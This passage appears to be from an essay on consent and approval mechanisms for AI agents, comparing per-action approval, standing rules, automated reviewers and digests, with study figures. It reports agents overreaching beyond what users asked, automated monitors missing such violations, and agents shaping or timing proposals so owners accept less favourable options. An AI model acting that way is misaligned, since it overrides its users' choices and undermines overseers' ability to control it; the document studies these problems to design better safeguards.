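| Standing rule | Good about the general class, poor about later cases | Good, since the person can decide at leisure | Depends on how narrow the rule is | Good if the person can find and change the rule |
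| Automated review | None at the time of the action | Depends on how the person came to switch it on | Weak if it relies on loosely related remarks | The person can switch it off but may not know what it has allowed |
| Approval of a digest | Declines as the digest grows | Weak if accepting is easier than refusing | Weak for a mixture of actions | Until the agent acts |
| Silence as agreement | Unknown, since the person may not have seen the message | Weak | Weak | Only during the waiting period |

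### Asking about consequences

Approving each action separately is less safe than it looks. The person decides about exactly one thing, but a request usually shows only the next step, and the harm may depend on earlier ones. The file for the auditor that Hossain and colleagues describe, for example, was a problem because of what the agent had copied into it several steps before.

Their remedy, consequence-oriented approval, has four parts. The request quotes the user's original restriction word for word. It names the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from an independent record rather than the agent's description. It states the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it, and it links every claim to evidence that the person can open. In the auditor case, the request would show that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and the person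 would compare this with "summary totals only". If the agent changes the file after the person approves, the system has to check again.

With this design, people answered 82% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57% for the short request. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as with a plain log of events.

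People also have to trust whatever program writes the summary. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A person who relies on the summary will probably approve most of the seven missed violations. A summary that marks missing evidence at least warns people about the other six.

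The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this cut the runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Software can therefore stop many clear violations, leaving people more time for the doubtful cases.

### Standing rules and the popularity of "ask"

A standing rule lets people decide once, at a time that suits them. Farronato and colleagues found strong support for this approach with cookies. People spent 7.34 seconds on a banner, which would amount to about $4 of their time a week if every site had one. The researchers' economic model implies that a single choice for the whole browser would benefit people by $3.70 a week more than the best possible banners, mainly by saving time. But an agent's actions vary far more than cookie decisions, which are much alike.

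Yan compared rules with other arrangements in the simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. A third group set rules at the start by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

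| | Approved every action | Model as filter | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Rules reduced the number of requests but blocked less overreach than requiring approval for every action. The difference was 20.1 percentage points (margin of error about 8 to 32 points), after adjusting for the order of the actions and differences between them. Total time did not differ reliably between the two groups, partly because setting the rules took about half a minute.

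People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under the rules, and people approved the other 133 when asked. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Choosing "never" would have blocked nothing they needed, but they could not have known that when they set the rule.

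It is unclear why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting rules already made them feel protected. Yan added 19 people to this group after random assignment had ended, but the gap among the first 16 was larger, at 25 points.

The result does not prove that people's consent was worse, because someone who approves an action outside the original request, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, may want it. It is more worrying that people approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the agent should never take, though some may have changed their minds after seeing the details. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of how well an arrangement protects people.

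A person who chooses "ask" decides only how the agent will seek consent later. Ploug and Holm have proposed a similar choice for medical samples, called meta-consent, in which people decide in advance how researchers should ask them. *The case against meta-consent* (2020) argues that this is a burden and that ethics does not require it. The objection partly applies to agents too, since a person who chooses "ask" for everything has set four rules but must still decide on every action the agent proposes.

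### Reusing consent within limits

Narrower rules may be easier to commit to. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that turns each approval into a rule with stated limits. If an agent asks to search a sales folder, the person can let it search one file, the whole folder, or a wider area. ConLeash records where the information comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. Later actions within those limits run without a new request, but a search of the person's whole home folder prompts one. People can also set bans that no approval overrides, such as a ban on sending strangers files from outside the project. That ban still applies if the agent compresses a file first.

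Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary system with an "always allow" button. They gave lasting permissions in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary system. Earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions under ConLeash, and 15 of the 16 preferred it.

These figures show that people will give lasting permissions when the limits are clear. The study did not measure whether people refused harmful actions more often. Thirteen participants said they normally use "always allow" just to dismiss requests, yet they seldom chose it in the ordinary system, so they were probably more careful than usual.

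Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions, and ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. The researchers defined those limits themselves, in the same terms that ConLeash uses. ConLeash relies on a language model to describe each action and cannot yet express a limit such as "only today". It still meets the specificity condition much better than a rule that allows all spending or all deletion, because each permission starts from a real case.

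### When software judges whether someone consented

Automated review saves the most attention because the person normally sees no request. According to Anthropic, actions in Claude Code that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do edits inside the project. A language model reviews the rest, first with a fast check that blocks anything doubtful, then with a slower one that reconsiders whatever was blocked. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer method. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the person.

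The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent did, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions. Its central rule is that anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "can we fix this?" is a question and doesn't authorise a repair.

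Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook a related remark for consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found none worth the side effects.

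Whether such a reviewer can replace a person depends partly on what consent is for. If consent is meant to protect people from harm, the case for automated review is strong, because it stopped far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 human testers did in the separate experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. But if consent also exists so that people can run their own affairs, a reviewer can only check whether someone has already agreed, not agree on their behalf.

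This limit matters especially for unasked proposals. If an agent proposes to move its owner to another flight and the owner has never mentioned changing flights, a reviewer that follows Anthropic's rule should block the change or have the agent ask. The decision then depends on the owner's attention again. In Yan's experiment, the filter model passed all seven overreaching actions to people, who approved 46% of them.

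### Approving everything at once, or nothing at all

A person who approves a whole digest with one button consents only to what they have taken in. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested a similar button on 150 university students in two countries. The students chose which uses of their data to allow on a website. Those who had a "select all" button agreed to more uses, remembered their choices less well and regretted them more often. Their regret suggests that some of them agreed to uses they did not want.

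Button layout matters too. Farronato and colleagues found that hiding "reject all" behind an extra click reduced refusals by 17.8% on websites that participants had been told to visit, and by 9.4% in their ordinary browsing. Changing the colour or order of the buttons had much less effect. A digest should therefore make declining everything, or a single item, as easy as approving everything.

European law largely rejects silence as agreement. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a box the website has already ticked is not valid consent, and the National Law Review reports that Germany's Federal Supreme Court followed it in 2020. Under the European guidelines, scrolling down a page is not valid consent either.

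Silence is easy to misread. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, closing the cookie banner without choosing was the second most common response, after accepting all cookies. Most participants (52.2%) believed that closing the banner meant refusing cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance.

Farronato and colleagues still conclude that if each website has to ask separately, acceptance is the best default for consumers overall, because most people accept anyway. That may be true of cookies, but a default that benefits most people does not mean the rest have consented.

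Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions so the person can cancel them. Suppose people would object to 10% of these actions but see only 70% of the countdowns in time. Then 3% of all these actions go ahead against their wishes, or about one every three days at ten actions a day. Many people would accept that for archiving newsletters. If they choose this arrangement in advance, their consent comes from that choice, not from staying silent during a countdown. Otherwise, the countdown lets them stop an action but doesn't mean they agreed to it.

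### When the agent chooses the question

Consent does not depend on who raised the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient can consent to an examination that the doctor suggested, and an owner can likewise consent to an agent's unasked proposal. But the agent also chooses what its owner considers, when to raise it and how to describe it.

In a hypothetical example, an agent notices that its owner's phone contract is about to end. Compared with doing nothing, renewing it would save $20 a year, dropping an unused second line $90, and switching carriers $120. The agent proposes only the renewal. The owner compares it with doing nothing and reasonably agrees.

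This approval can meet all four conditions. The proposal is accurate, the owner is free to refuse, the action is specific, and the owner can cancel within two weeks. Yet the owner saves $100 less than they could have. If people accept anything that is better than doing nothing, whoever chooses the proposal largely determines the outcome. The agent may have stopped looking too soon, or its provider may earn a commission on renewals, and the owner can't tell which from the message.

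The agent still helped, since without it the owner might have forgotten the contract and saved nothing. It is unfair to expect every proposal to cover every possibility, but for a large or lasting commitment, the agent should name the main alternatives and disclose any interest its provider has in the owner's decision.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Someone who asks an agent to find a new phone contract has usually thought about it already, but someone who receives an unasked proposal may not have. For important decisions, the agent could say that the contract ends on Friday and ask what the owner wants before recommending anything. That takes more of the owner's time, so it makes little sense for minor matters such as newsletters.

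Timing can undermine consent even if nobody intends it to. Suppose people accept 40% of proposals at ten in the morning and 60% at ten at night. An agent trained to raise its acceptance rate will learn to send its proposals at night, though the extra approvals may come from people too tired to object. The developer could check by asking a sample of people the next morning whether they would make the same choice again.

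### What a budget leaves out

A cap gives the agent even more influence over what its owner considers. With a cap of five, the assistant in the invented example drops 25 of its 30 proposals. This does not violate anyone's consent, because nothing happens to the owner without their agreement. The owner also has more time for the five that remain, which makes those approvals more meaningful. But the assistant, not the owner, decided against the other 25, and the owner may not know about them.

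Exempting approval requests from the cap removes the agent's reason to act without asking, but the owner may still receive more requests than they can properly consider. The provider should therefore also limit how much work the agent starts that will need approval. If the owner has no attention left to judge a payment, the payment should wait. For matters that can't wait, the owner needs to set a standing rule in advance.

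The owner should be able to see every proposal the agent dropped, with a short reason. Reading all 25 each day would use up much of the attention the cap was meant to save, so the agent could instead show five at random each week. If one dropped proposal in 25 was worth sending, a sample of five has an 18% chance of including one. Over ten weeks the chance rises to 87%, enough for most owners to notice that the cap or the agent's judgement needs changing.

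Some patterns in an agent's proposals are invisible to any single owner. An agent might regularly suggest renewing contracts with its provider's business partners and never suggest leaving them, but each owner would see only one or two unremarkable proposals. An independent auditor with records from thousands of people could detect the pattern. The provider needs the same records to correct mistakes, but it shouldn't be the only one to check them, because it may profit from the pattern.

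Dropped proposals can reveal debts, illnesses and job applications, so an auditor should receive them without names and with only the detail the audit needs. An employer has good reason to see what a work agent withheld about customers or deadlines, but not what an employee's personal agent withheld.
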